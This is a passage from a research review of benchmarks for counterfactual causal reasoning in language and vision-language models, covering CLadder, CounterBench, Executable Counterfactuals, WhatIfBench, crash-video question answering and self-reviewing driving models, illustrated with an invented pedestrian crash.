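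Replacing variable names with placeholders is a fairer test on CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023. CLadder is a program that generates yes-or-no questions from formal causal models. Each question states which variables affect which and gives the probabilities needed for the answer, so the names should not matter. On interventional questions, placeholders reduced average accuracy from 61.8% to 54.2% for five small models (Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) and by 6.7 points for the nine large models. Yu and Zhou made the models answer without writing out any steps, so these results are weak evidence about models that reason before answering.

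Newer reasoning models regularly score over 90% on CLadder. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that this reflects causal reasoning. They found that the program that generates CLadder's questions leaves patterns in them. Many questions about an average treatment effect, for example, require only comparing the first two probabilities. A random forest that used only superficial features of the text scored 87%. When they deleted the background and the causal structure from the questions, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But on one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" turned GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

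Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned the patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. The deletions alone don't prove this, since someone who sees two probabilities and no causal structure can sensibly guess that the larger one indicates the direction of the effect. A weakness of yes-or-no questions is that such a guess can be correct. In the earlier example of fast drivers on safer roads, a model that compared only the raw collision rates would correctly answer that slowing down helps, even though it had ignored the confounder and missed most of the effect.

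Calculation can also fail when the facts conflict with what a model has learned. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tests models on the same questions with an original and an altered database. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both when it only had to look up an entry. Its accuracy was lower on the altered database by 10 points for questions that required several steps and by 19 points for the most complex ones. A crash record with an unusual combination of facts could cause similar errors, especially if the answer depends on several of them.

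### Formal questions with nothing hidden

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues) uses invented names such as "Ziklo" to try to rule out recall. Each of its 1,200 yes-or-no questions involves five to nine events. A basic question states that X causes V₁, V₁ causes V₂ and so on up to Y, and asks whether Y would occur without X. If each event happens only when its cause does, removing X removes every later event, so the answer is no. Harder questions change two events at once, nest one supposition inside another, add an observed event or include a confounder.

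Half of the correct answers are "yes", so guessing scores about 50%. The table gives the accuracy of some of the models under three kinds of prompt.

| Model | No special instructions | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 50.6% | 49.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 59.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% | 89.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6% | 59.0% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 71.0% | 89.9% |
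| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% | 91.8% |

CausalCoT is a prompt that makes the model write down the causal graph, the type of question and the given facts before it answers. In a sample of errors under this prompt, 86% were made in working through the consequences and 12% in reading the causal relations. Chen, Singh and colleagues therefore wrote CoIn, which makes the model work forward one event at a time and then check each step. The large gains from CoIn suggest that most of these models could do the individual steps but did not do so reliably without instructions.

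CoIn includes a step called abduction, but Vashishtha and colleagues count CounterBench among the tests that state every relevant fact. This is true even of questions with an observed event, at least in the published example, where the observation supplies a starting fact. CounterBench therefore tests whether a model can calculate the result of a change through a long causal chain.

Two studies report conflicting scores for newer models on CounterBench. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) report scores from 76.7% for Qwen3-Max to 85.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 83.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.0%. Clarke and colleagues report scores between 48.6% and 52.2% for all the frontier models they tested. Different prompts might explain the gap, because changing only the prompt moved DeepSeek-V3's score by 40 points. Even the higher scores are weak evidence of reasoning,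 because a random forest that Clarke and colleagues trained on superficial features of CLadder questions scored 79.1% on CounterBench.

### A program with a hidden number

The tests in *Executable Counterfactuals*, by Vashishtha and colleagues, do require abduction. One of their programs takes an input x, draws a whole number r from 2 to 8 at random, and follows these rules:

- If x is above 15 and r is below 5, return x + r.
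- If x is above 15 and r is 5 or more, return r × x.
- If x is 15 or less, return r − x.

Suppose the program returned −4 for an input of 10. The counterfactual question is what it would have returned for 19 with the same r. Since r − 10 = −4, r must have been 6. Because 19 is above 15 and r is at least 5, the program would have returned 6 × 19 = 114. Running it again with an input of 19 and a new r could give any of seven results between 21 and 152. The paired interventional version states that r was 6, leaving only the multiplication.

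More than one hidden number often fits the evidence. If the same program returned only the remainder after dividing its result by 4, the first run would have returned 0, and r could have been 2 or 6. For an input of 19, the output could be 1 or 2, and a model has to give both for an exact match. The table shows how often some of the models found exactly the right set of answers.

| Model | Short branching programs | Long branching programs | Three hidden numbers | Programs with a repeating loop |
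|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22% | 29% | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20% | 33% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 33% | 42% | 4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 61% | 59% | 59% | 47% |
| QwQ-32B | 55% | 73% | 41% | 59% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 90% | 42% | 74% |

Vashishtha and colleagues report that the accuracy of strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet fell by 25 to 40% from the interventional to the counterfactual versions. Models without special training in reasoning mostly scored below 10% on the problems with loops but could score above 70% on the same problems once they knew the hidden number, so the programs themselves were not the main obstacle. They also report that reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and o4-mini solved less than half of the counterfactual problems, but the paper's scores support this only for programs with three hidden numbers.

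The models' written reasoning commonly went wrong in three ways. Some models tried every possible value of the hidden number, and some split the problem into needless cases. Others picked a value, including one that assumed it was 3 because the problem would otherwise be too complex. Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini rate the reasoning separately for its plan and its calculations. Larger Qwen2.5 models calculated better but did not plan better. On three of the four kinds of program, the version with 7 billion parameters planned the abduction better than the one with 32 billion.

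These ratings are probably too low for some valid reasoning. Under the rating instructions, a solution gets the lowest mark for planning if it begins by trying all the hidden values without using the observed output. But trying values and discarding those that don't fit is a valid way to do abduction, and Davis's reconstruction program did something similar with thousands of possible histories. This method fails only if the model makes a mistake or runs out of space. Vashishtha and colleagues also told the models not to run the code, whereas a model that could run it could check seven values instantly.

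The paper also includes word problems. In one, an office orders six catering trays at $68 each. The caterer takes 14% off the price of the trays, then adds an unstated fee for each tray, and the total is $353.88. The question is what eleven trays would have cost. Six trays come to $408, or $350.88 after the discount, so the fees totaled $3, or 50 cents per tray. Eleven trays would have cost $643.28 after the discount plus $5.50 in fees, or $648.78.

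This problem can be solved without working out the fee. The price and the fee both depend on the number of trays, so the total is proportional to that number, and multiplying $353.88 by 11/6 gives $648.78. This shortcut fails when the fee is flat, as it is in some problems in the set. With a flat fee of $3, for example, the correct total would be $646.28. On the whole set, GPT-4o scored 93% with the hidden amount disclosed and 69% without it, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 95% and 82%. These gaps might have been larger if no problem had a shortcut and all of them required abduction.

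These results are all for models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't measure the ability of current models. The best model tested, o4-mini, solved 90% of the long branching programs, and newer models may solve most of the puzzles easily. The test will still be useful after the scores are out of date, because it distinguishes a failure to infer the hidden condition from a failure to calculate.

### Training a model to do abduction

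Vashishtha and colleagues also tried to teach abduction to three small Qwen2.5 models, using only short branching programs. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learned to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In *reinforcement learning*, it produced its own solutions and received a reward only when its final set of answers was exactly right. The table shows how often the largest of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, gave exactly the right answers.

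| Qwen2.5-7B | Short branching programs | Long branching programs | Three hidden numbers | Programs with a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59% | 42% | 23% | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 68% | 58% | 36% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved results on the kind of program in the training data, but helped much less on programs with three hidden numbers and not at all on programs with loops or on word problems. Reinforcement learning improved results on every kind of program and on the word problems, although the model had practised only on code. The trained model still failed on more than 90% of the programs with loops. Most of its errors on these programs and those with three hidden numbers seem to have been calculation mistakes made after forming a sound plan. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved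 44% of the short programs after supervised fine-tuning but only 20% after reinforcement learning.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026), which proposes a check called double counterfactual consistency, suggests that models need such training because ordinary training data contain questions about how things are but few examples of how the same situation would have turned out under a changed premise. Crash files have the same limitation, because they record only one of each crash's potential outcomes. Fine-tuning on severity labels therefore can't teach a model to answer counterfactual questions.

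Reinforcement learning needs answers that a program can check, and real crashes don't provide them. But researchers could use equations like Davis's to simulate crashes with a known reaction time, then hide that time from the model. A model trained this way might not do better on real crash reports, because those reports contain vague and mistaken statements and the equations might be wrong for some of the crashes.

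Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, studied how a network can learn abduction in a much simpler setting. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of numbers. Each sequence contained pairs of x and y from the equation

y = βx + u,

where the slope β was the same throughout the sequence and the hidden offset u differed from pair to pair. The network then had to predict what y would have been for one of those pairs if x had been different.

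Suppose the slope is 2 and the chosen pair is x = 3 and y = 7, so the offset is 1. For x = 5, the answer is 2 × 5 + 1 = 11, whereas the slope alone would give 10. The network is not given the slope, so it has to estimate it from the other pairs before it can find the offset.

The trained transformers came close to the best possible predictions when given enough pairs. Miller and colleagues then removed parts of the network to find out which ones mattered. Without *attention*, the mechanism that lets a transformer use information from earlier in a sequence, giving the network more pairs did not improve its predictions. With the same total number of attention units, networks with more layers did better. Greater variety in the training data also reduced errors. Three older types of network also learned the task.

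These experiments show that a transformer can learn to infer a hidden value and reuse it, but the networks were small, saw only numbers and practised exactly this task, so the results don't show that any deployed language model has learned to do so. Miller and colleagues also assume no confounding, and their mathematical argument requires that, once the equation is known, x and y together determine the hidden value exactly. A collision doesn't determine it exactly. In the first toy model of the invented crash, knowing that a car at 70 km/h hit the pedestrian leaves two possible stopping limits.

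### Open questions without an agreed answer

Counterfactual questions about the past rarely specify the variables involved. Wang, Du and colleagues built WhatIfBench from 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. They selected these from 611 candidates on public websites, including Quora and an alternate history forum. Of the 220 questions, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 combine the two. Models answer in free text, and there is no single correct answer.

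GPT-5.4 gives each answer two scores, and the final score is their average. For the *process score*, it breaks the answer into claims and marks where one claim is said to cause another. The score is the share of these causal links that GPT-5.4 finds explicitly stated when it reads the answer a second time. The *rubric score* measures how well the answer meets criteria for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms.

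| Model | Process score | Rubric score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9% | 63.3% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4% | 54.8% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.4% | 52.2% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8% | 54.5% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1% | 46.5% | 52.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1% | 49.9% | 52.0% |

GPT-5.5 had the best final score, 64.62%, but this is not the percentage of questions it answered correctly. The process score measures whether an answer states its causal links, not whether they are true. For example, an answer might state that a slower car needs more room to stop and would therefore have hit the pedestrian harder. Both claims are false, but the explicit link between them would count towards the process score. The mistake might lower the rubric score if the criteria covered braking.

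The scores also depend on how strict the judge is. The judge, GPT-5.4, is instructed to be "adversarially strict" and to reject a link by default. Human auditors accepted about 90% of a sample of the extracted links as valid, far more than GPT-5.4 accepted for any of the six models. Strict judging may therefore explain some of the shortfall. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since Claude Sonnet 5 put all six in the same order when it was the judge instead. It gave GPT-5.5 a final score of 65.1%.

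WhatIfBench may largely measure how well a model writes a thorough explanation, rather than counterfactual reasoning in particular. Its ranking of the six models has a correlation of 0.94 with a general index of model ability, compared with 0.37 for CounterBench.

Its analysis of weak answers is more useful for crash questions. Wang, Du and colleagues labelled the problems in answers with a final score below 60%, often giving one answer several labels. The most common problem for every model was a *causal gap*, where the answer asserts a consequence without the steps that lead to it. This problem appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. An answer about the invented crash would have a causal gap if it said that the pedestrian would have survived at 60 without saying whether the car would have stopped or hit him more slowly.

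*Premise drift*, where the answer departs from the change it is supposed to consider, affected 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 39% of those from Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In a crash analysis, for example, an answer could set the speed to 60 and later use the braking distance for 70. Weak answers also left out mechanisms, from 19% of GPT-5.5's to 57% of Qwen3-Max's. Others broke a long chain of consequences into disconnected parts, as 42% of GPT-5.5's weak answers did. These percentages cover only weak answers, so they don't show how often each model makes such errors overall.

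WhatIfBench mostly tests whether a model can recall relevant knowledge and follow a change through a long series of consequences. It doesn't require the model to infer hidden facts about a particular event from evidence such as skid marks.

### From puzzles to crash reports

Some crash questions are easier than these tests because they rely on standard physics. A model can recall the equations for a braking car and apply them to the numbers in the crash report, which takes only a few steps. Reasoning models in 2025 were already nearly perfect on the code puzzles when they had all the numbers, so it is not surprising when a model correctly answers a crash question that states every relevant number.

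In the invented crash with a measured distance of 50 m and friction of 0.7, the reaction time is missing, so three answers look reasonable, each with correct physics.

| Treatment of the reaction time | Answer for 60 km/h |
|---|---|
| Assume the usual 1.5 seconds | The car would have stopped |
| Allow 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, but ignore the collision | 64% chance of stopping |
| Allow 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, and rule out times that would have avoided the collision at 70 | 47% chance of stopping |

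Assuming 1.5 seconds is the same mistake as assuming that r was 3, but it is harder to notice because engineers routinely use 1.5 seconds. The 64% answers the interventional question, about any driver who meets a pedestrian at that distance. Only the 47% is based on the fact that this driver hit someone. If a court asked whether the lower speed would more likely than not have prevented the collision, the first two answers would imply yes and the third would imply no.

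A model that solved every code puzzle might still get this wrong. The puzzles ask for every output that fits the evidence, which here would be both "stopped" and "did not stop", and that wouldn't help a court. A crash question also requires probabilities for the hidden conditions, which have to come from outside the report. The program above specifies the possible values of r, but a crash analyst isn't given the range of reaction times, and the 47% depends heavily on it. Sometimes the best answer is that the evidence can't settle the question. *CausalT5k* (2026) tests whether models decline to answer in such cases, which none of the scores above measure.

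Crash evidence is also less exact than the output of a program. A skid mark gives only an approximate speed, and a witness may be wrong about where the pedestrian stepped out. When the evidence is video, a model has to extract the speeds and positions before it can reason about them, and separate benchmarks test this extraction.

Researchers could adapt the paired design of *Executable Counterfactuals* to crash reports by writing one version of a report that states the reaction time and another that omits it. If a model answers correctly when the stated time is 1.5 or 1.9 seconds, but is just as certain when no time is given, the fault is in its abduction rather than its physics. Further versions could add a throw distance, to check whether the model's probability that the car would have stopped rises after a short throw and falls after a long one.

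## How well models answer counterfactual questions about crash video

In the invented crash, the answer to the lawyer's question depended on how long the driver took to react, which nobody recorded. A roadside camera might show this. If the video shows the car's brake lights going on 1.9 seconds after the pedestrian comes out from behind the van, the car would still have hit him if it had been travelling at 60 km/h. Video can also show where everyone was and whether something blocked the driver's view. But no camera measures the grip of the tyres, and a dashboard camera doesn't film the driver's foot. Measuring distances in metres from video also requires something of known size in the picture, such as lane markings.

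A vision-language model usually receives only a sample of a video's frames. Sixteen frames spread over a ten-second clip are about 0.6 seconds apart, and a car at 70 km/h travels 12 m between one frame and the next. This spacing is too coarse to distinguish a reaction time of 1.9 seconds from the usual 1.5 seconds, which would have let the car stop. Several of the studies below used 16 frames or fewer.

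### What the benchmarks call counterfactual

Counterfactual questions about real traffic video largely date back to *SUTD-TrafficQA* (Xu, Huang and Liu, 2021). Its 10,080 clips last 1 to 70 seconds and come mostly from sites such as YouTube and Bilibili. Annotators wrote 62,535 multiple-choice questions about them. Some questions only require a description of the scene. Others are about what happened before the clip began, what will happen next or why a crash occurred. One example of a counterfactual question is "what if the blue sedan had not accelerated?" A separate group, called introspection, includes questions such as what a pedestrian could have done to avoid a collision. These are also counterfactual because they require comparing the crash with an alternative.

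The answer counted as correct for each question is the one the annotator chose after watching the clip. This works when the answer is obvious, as when a car drifts out of its lane into a barrier. It would not work for deciding whether a pedestrian collision at 70 km/h would still have happened at 60, because nobody reconstructed the crashes. Some questions are also too vague to have one answer. *Traffic-Domain Video Question Answering with Automatic Captioning* (2023) quotes one about whether the accident would still happen with fewer vehicles, which depends on whether the missing vehicles include one of those that collided.

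In 2021, the best system chose the right answer from four options 37% of the time. Two systems that read only the text scored 25% and 27%, close to guessing, while three volunteers who watched the clips averaged 95%. The systems were small networks that predate modern vision-language models, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The scores also combine all types of question. Because the original data did not divide the questions by type, *Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering* (2022) had to sort them before reporting a gain of 5.3 points on the counterfactual ones. *A Study of Situational Reasoning for Traffic Understanding* (2023) describes a text version of the same material in which counterfactual questions are much rarer than other types, so a good overall score can hide poor counterfactual answers.

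Newer traffic benchmarks use "counterfactual" for questions about things that are absent from the video. *InterAct-Video* (2025) gives the example "Was there an orange bus?", asked about a video without one. *UDVideoQA* (2026) similarly describes counterfactual inference as a test of whether a model reports things that are not there. Such errors matter, but a model can answer the bus question by looking at the video, without considering how events could have gone differently.

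### Answering without the video

A model might also do well without looking. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, tested this on four sets of multiple-choice questions about crash videos. They ran four open vision-language models on each set twice, once with 16 frames from the video and once with only the question and the answer options. They then calculated two measures:

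Blind Gap = accuracy without video − accuracy of guessing,

Visual Gain = accuracy with video − accuracy without video.

A high Blind Gap means that models can answer many of the questions from the text alone. The table shows both measures in percentage points, averaged across the four models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without video | Accuracy with video | Blind Gap | Visual Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
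| MM-AU | 53.3% | 48.6% | 33.3 | −4.6 |
| VRU-Accident | 46.9% | 62.6% | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| AccidentBench | 30.0% | 33.1% | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 30.9% | 42.7% | 5.9 | 11.8 |

On MM-AU, a collection of crashes filmed from dashboard cameras, all four models did better without the video. The question is always "What is the cause of the accident?", and the wrong options are causes of other types of accident. One identically worded answer is correct 234 times, so a model that picks the most familiar-sounding cause will often be right. When Korkut and colleagues raised the number of frames given to one model from 8 to 64 and then 256, its accuracy fell each time. They attribute this to the benchmark, though small models may also be bad at using long videos. Under either explanation, a high score on MM-AU is poor evidence that a model understood the crash.

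MM-AU does not contain counterfactual questions. SUTD-TrafficQA does, and its results are better, since the text reveals little about the answers and the video adds about 12 points. But the audit does not separate the counterfactual questions from the rest. Much of the gain could come from questions about the type of road or the number of cars, which a model can answer from the scene alone. VRU-Accident, which covers crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, includes questions about how the accident could have been prevented. The video helps most on this benchmark, but the models could answer nearly half of the questions without it.

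Korkut and colleagues also score individual questions to find a *shortcut*, a pattern that yields the right answer without the evidence. The Shortcut Score is

S = T − V.

T is high when text-only models answer correctly and with confidence, and V is high when the video makes vision-language models more confident in the right answer. Keeping only the MM-AU questions with a score of 0.1 or less reduced the set from 2,453 to 836. The video improved the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision, which was not used to select the questions, by 7.4 points on the smaller set but made almost no difference on the full set.

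Some of this improvement comes from the selection method, which keeps questions on which video helped similar models. The method could also discard a good question because those models were too weak to use the video. All four vision-language models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models are thought to have. A stronger model might get more from the frames, but it might also guess better from the text, so each new model should also be tested without video.

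### Real crashes with generated endings

Another way to find out whether a model uses the video is to change the video and keep the question. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CCTVBench*, took 305 real crash clips and gave each a second version without the crash. They kept the beginning of the clip and used Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, to continue it from the last few frames before the events that led to the crash. GPT-5 then wrote pairs of descriptions, one true of the real crash and one false, and people checked the results. In one scene, the car carrying the camera and a black car have a T-bone collision, in which the front of one car hits the side of the other. For that scene, the questions amount to these:

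| Question | Real crash | Generated version |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a T-bone collision with the black car? | Yes | No |
| Was there a rear-end collision with the black car? | No | No |

A model gets credit for a set only if all four answers are right. A model that always says "no" gets three of the four answers right but completes no sets. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on the "yes" cases and on the "no" cases, is 50%. A program that says "yes" at random a quarter of the time would complete 10.5% of the sets. The last column of the table shows how often a model said "yes" to the true description with the real video and "no" to the same description with the generated video.

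| Model | Balanced accuracy | Complete sets | Correct change of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 70.4% | 25.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.7% | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70.4% | 18.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 57.5% | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 64.9% | 11.4% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 60.3% | 10.7% | 13.0% |
| VideoLLaMA3 7B | 58.5% | 6.6% | 20.0% |
| PLLaVA 7B | 57.4% | 3.9% | 8.9% |

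InternVL3.5 8B, the best open model, barely beat the random program. GPT-5 mini did clearly better but still completed only 26% of the sets. It answered both questions correctly for 57% of the real videos and 55% of the generated ones, so it would have completed 31% of the sets if its successes on the two videos were unrelated. Because it completed fewer, it seems to have favored the same answer for some scenes, whichever video it saw. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

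Zhou and colleagues sort the failures into four types, and a single set can contain several:

- *Positive omission* is a "no" to the true description of the real crash.
- *Positive swap* is a "yes" to the false description of the real crash.
- *Negative hallucination* is a "yes" to either description of the crash-free video.
- *Mutual-exclusivity violation* is a "yes" to both descriptions of the same video.

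GPT-5 nano's errors were mostly missed crashes, while GPT-5 mini more often reported crashes in the crash-free videos. This difference would matter to a road agency that used such a model to search camera footage.

A model's answers can also change with the video even if the model doesn't understand it. When the video changed, the smallest VideoLLaMA3 model changed its answer about the true description in 41% of the sets. The direction of the change was nearly random. It was right in 22% of the sets and wrong in 19%, where the model answered "no" for the real crash and "yes" for the crash-free version. GPT-5 mini changed its answer in 37% of the sets, but in the wrong direction in only 8%.

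The paired videos can also improve a model's answers through *contrastive decoding*. At each step, a model gives every possible next word a score. The method computes these scores for both videos and combines them as

z = (1 + α) × z(this video) − α × z(other video),

where α sets the strength of the contrast. Suppose a model's score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no" by 0.4 with the real crash and by 0.1 with the crash-free version, so it says "yes" to both. With α = 1, the margins become 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7 and 2 × 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.2, and both answers are now correct.

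This raised the share of complete sets from 10.7% to 18.6% for Qwen3-VL 8B, and from 7.6% to 9.9% for the 2B version. For the larger model, contrasting the video with a noisy copy of itself gave 14.6%, and contrasting it with a copy that had most frames removed gave 12.7%. Zhou and colleagues describe the method as a calibration that doesn't improve what the model perceives. The method also requires the other video, so for a new crash, an analyst would first have to generate a crash-free version. The model's answer would then depend partly on details added by the generator.

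### Is a generated video a valid counterfactual?

A counterfactual question specifies a change and asks what would result. Zhou and colleagues' generator is instead instructed to continue with normal traffic and no accidents, without specifying what changed to prevent the crash. For the invented crash, the generated version might show the car slowing down, the pedestrian waiting at the kerb or no pedestrian at all. It would end safely whether or not the car could have stopped from 60.

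The researchers also could not easily have asked for a crash at a lower speed, because they found that current generators make convincing normal traffic but struggle to produce physically plausible accidents. If an analyst used such a tool to show a jury what would have happened at 60, the video might end safely only because the tool is better at generating safe outcomes.

Zhou and colleagues checked the quality of the videos. A simple classifier could tell real clips from generated ones only 54% of the time, and the generated clips were closer to the real crashes than to unrelated normal driving on two standard similarity measures. These results make it less likely that a model could succeed by spotting the generator's flaws, but they don't show that the generated events follow from the situation before the crash.

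The videos can therefore test whether a model notices that the crash is missing, but they don't provide answers to questions about what would have prevented it. Even the benchmark's own counterfactual questions don't fit the format well. For example, a question might ask whether the collision would have been avoided if the silver car had waited. The format requires "no" for the crash-free version, but in that version the question has a false premise, because there was no collision to avoid. The counterfactual and causal questions were the hardest for the models. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some ambiguity may remain after their checks, and it may account for some of the errors.

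### Driving models that review their own plans

Developers of self-driving cars use what-if reasoning for a different purpose, to check a car's plan before it acts. A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images and produces a path for the car to follow. In *Counterfactual VLA*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained one to make this check. The model first writes a plan for the next 6.4 seconds, such as keeping its speed and lane. It can then briefly describe what would happen if it followed that plan, and revise the plan before producing a path. In one example, the first plan failed to slow for a crossing pedestrian, and the revised plan was to slow down and wait.

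To make the training examples, the researchers ran an earlier version of the model twice on each scene, once with its own plan and once with the plan the human driver followed. They kept the scenes where the human's plan led to a clearly better path. A larger model then wrote an explanation of what was wrong with the earlier model's plan. The driving data, 80,000 hours from 25 countries, belong to Nvidia and are not public.

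Peng and colleagues measured collisions by checking whether the path crossed another road user's trajectory within five seconds. Some versions of the model also received the car's intended route.

| Model | Collision rate without route | Collision rate with route |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 2.44% | not tested |
| Written plan, no review | 2.24% | 1.96% |
| Plan with review, first round of training | 1.91% | 1.77% |
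| Plan with review, second round of training | 1.94% | 1.74% |

The paper's headline figure of 20.5% fewer collisions compares the last row with the first, so it includes the benefit of writing a plan at all. Compared with a model that writes a plan but doesn't review it, the reduction is 13% without the route and 11% with it.

The reviews themselves may account for only part of that. Further tests measured how far the predicted path was from the one the human drove, using the closest of six attempts. Training with reviews reduced this error by 9%. With reviews switched off, the trained model's error was still 6% lower than before the training. Another model, trained on the same difficult scenes with the reviews deleted, also improved by 6%. About two thirds of the gain in accuracy therefore came without any review, probably from extra practice on hard scenes. Forcing the model to review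 every plan made its error 11% higher than that of the model without this training. When allowed to choose, it reviewed about 15% of its plans after the first round of training.

A driving model's review of its own plan is interventional. The car has not yet carried out the plan, so there is no outcome from which to infer hidden conditions. A model that reviews its plans well could still be unable to determine whether a particular crash would have happened at a lower speed.

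### Does counterfactual training teach more than braking?

In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) make the same objection to Counterfactual VLA and a similar system, and test questions about past events instead. They trained five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on dashboard camera clips. Each model had to report whether there was an accident and why, then choose whether the car should stop, slow down or keep its speed. Before choosing, one version of each model also had to write a counterfactual question, such as what would have happened if the pedestrian had obeyed the signal, and answer it.

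Counterfactual training made the models more likely to choose braking. All five got better at recognising clips that called for a stop, by 6 to 24 percentage points, but worse at recognising clips where the car should keep its speed, by 0.5 to 16 points. On videos of normal driving, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 25% of cases without counterfactual training and 69% with it. Further training with rewards for correct decisions did not remove the difference.

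Oh and Lee tested whether counterfactual training made the models' answers depend more on the object that caused the accident, as it might if the models had learned to reason about causes. They estimated which parts of the image influenced the words in each answer and measured how far these overlapped with that object. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B's decisions, the overlap was 17.4% without the training and 17.5% with it. For the other model they examined, the overlap rose from 7.8% to 8.6%.

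They also hid parts of the picture in the moments before the collision and counted how often each model changed its decision. In some runs they hid the object that caused the accident, and in others an irrelevant object or a random patch of background.

| Model | Counterfactual training | Cause hidden | Irrelevant object hidden | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | no | 45.5% | 46.3% | 47.5% |
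| | yes | 49.4% | 49.8% | 50.8% |
| InternVL2-2B | no | 40.8% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
| | yes | 45.1% | 40.4% | 41.6% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | no | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.2% |
| | yes | 38.2% | 37.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | no | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| | yes | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | no | 43.4% | 39.6% | 41.4% |
| | yes | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.3% |

People who did the same task changed their decisions much more often when the cause was hidden than when something else was hidden. The models changed theirs at nearly the same rate in all three conditions. InternVL2-2B was only about 4 points more sensitive to hiding the cause than to hiding an irrelevant object, both with and without the counterfactual training.

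In the table, hiding a random patch of background changed between 36% and 52% of decisions. Models this unstable might change many of their decisions even with nothing hidden, but the comparison doesn't include a run that tests this. The instability could also obscure a modest sensitivity to the cause of the accident. The masking test is therefore good evidence that these models don't reliably base their decisions on the cause, but weaker evidence about why.

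The training examples may also have been too easy to teach causal reasoning. Another model wrote them, and human reviewers judged 86 of the 100 they checked usable. For an accident, the instructions ask what would have happened if no accident had occurred, and the example answer is that there would have been no collision. A model can learn to give that answer without estimating speed or distance. For normal driving, the example answer is an imagined collision, which might encourage braking. Oh and Lee tested a related idea by adding either hazard warnings or harmless text to videos of normal driving. The counterfactual versions braked even more often after the harmless text than after the warnings, so alarming words alone don't explain the increase in braking.

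Oh and Lee suggest that a bias towards caution could explain some of the gains other researchers have reported from counterfactual training. A model they trained on an existing set of counterfactual driving examples moved at least 0.3 m sideways in 3% of cases, compared with 9% for a model trained without those examples. Most of the recorded drives in that data go straight ahead, so a model that rarely turns can have a low average error.

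This does not refute Peng and colleagues' results. Their model was trained on far more data, with explanations of its own mistakes, and some of its reviews led to bolder driving, such as an early lane change to get past a slow van. Oh and Lee also say their findings may not apply to specialised driving models. But Peng and colleagues scored paths, and Oh and Lee scored decisions and attention, so neither study measured whether a model's counterfactual answers were correct. Braking whenever the scene looks doubtful can avoid more collisions and may be sensible for a driver, but it doesn't help an investigator who needs to know whether braking earlier would have prevented a particular crash.

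*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) scored answers and paths separately. Its 7,285 questions are about ordinary driving in Boston and Singapore. Some concern objects that are easy to see but irrelevant, such as a parked car beside the road. A counterfactual question might be whether a car that went through a junction on green would still have gone if the light had been red. The best of 13 models, Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of all the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. No model scored above 67% on the counterfactual questions.

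The models that predicted the car's path most accurately did not answer the most questions correctly. UniDrive-VLA had the lowest average path error, 0.68 m compared with 1.79 m for Cosmos-Reason-2, but it answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Across the 13 models, the correlation between path error and correct answers was −0.1. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

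Training for driving also seemed to make the answers worse. Four of the driving models scored between 2 and 34 points lower than general-purpose models built on the same language models. Some of this loss may come from the format of the answers rather than the reasoning, because Chembu and colleagues marked an answer wrong if their program couldn't read it. Alpamayo-1.5, which had the largest loss, scored 37%, well below the score expected from guessing.

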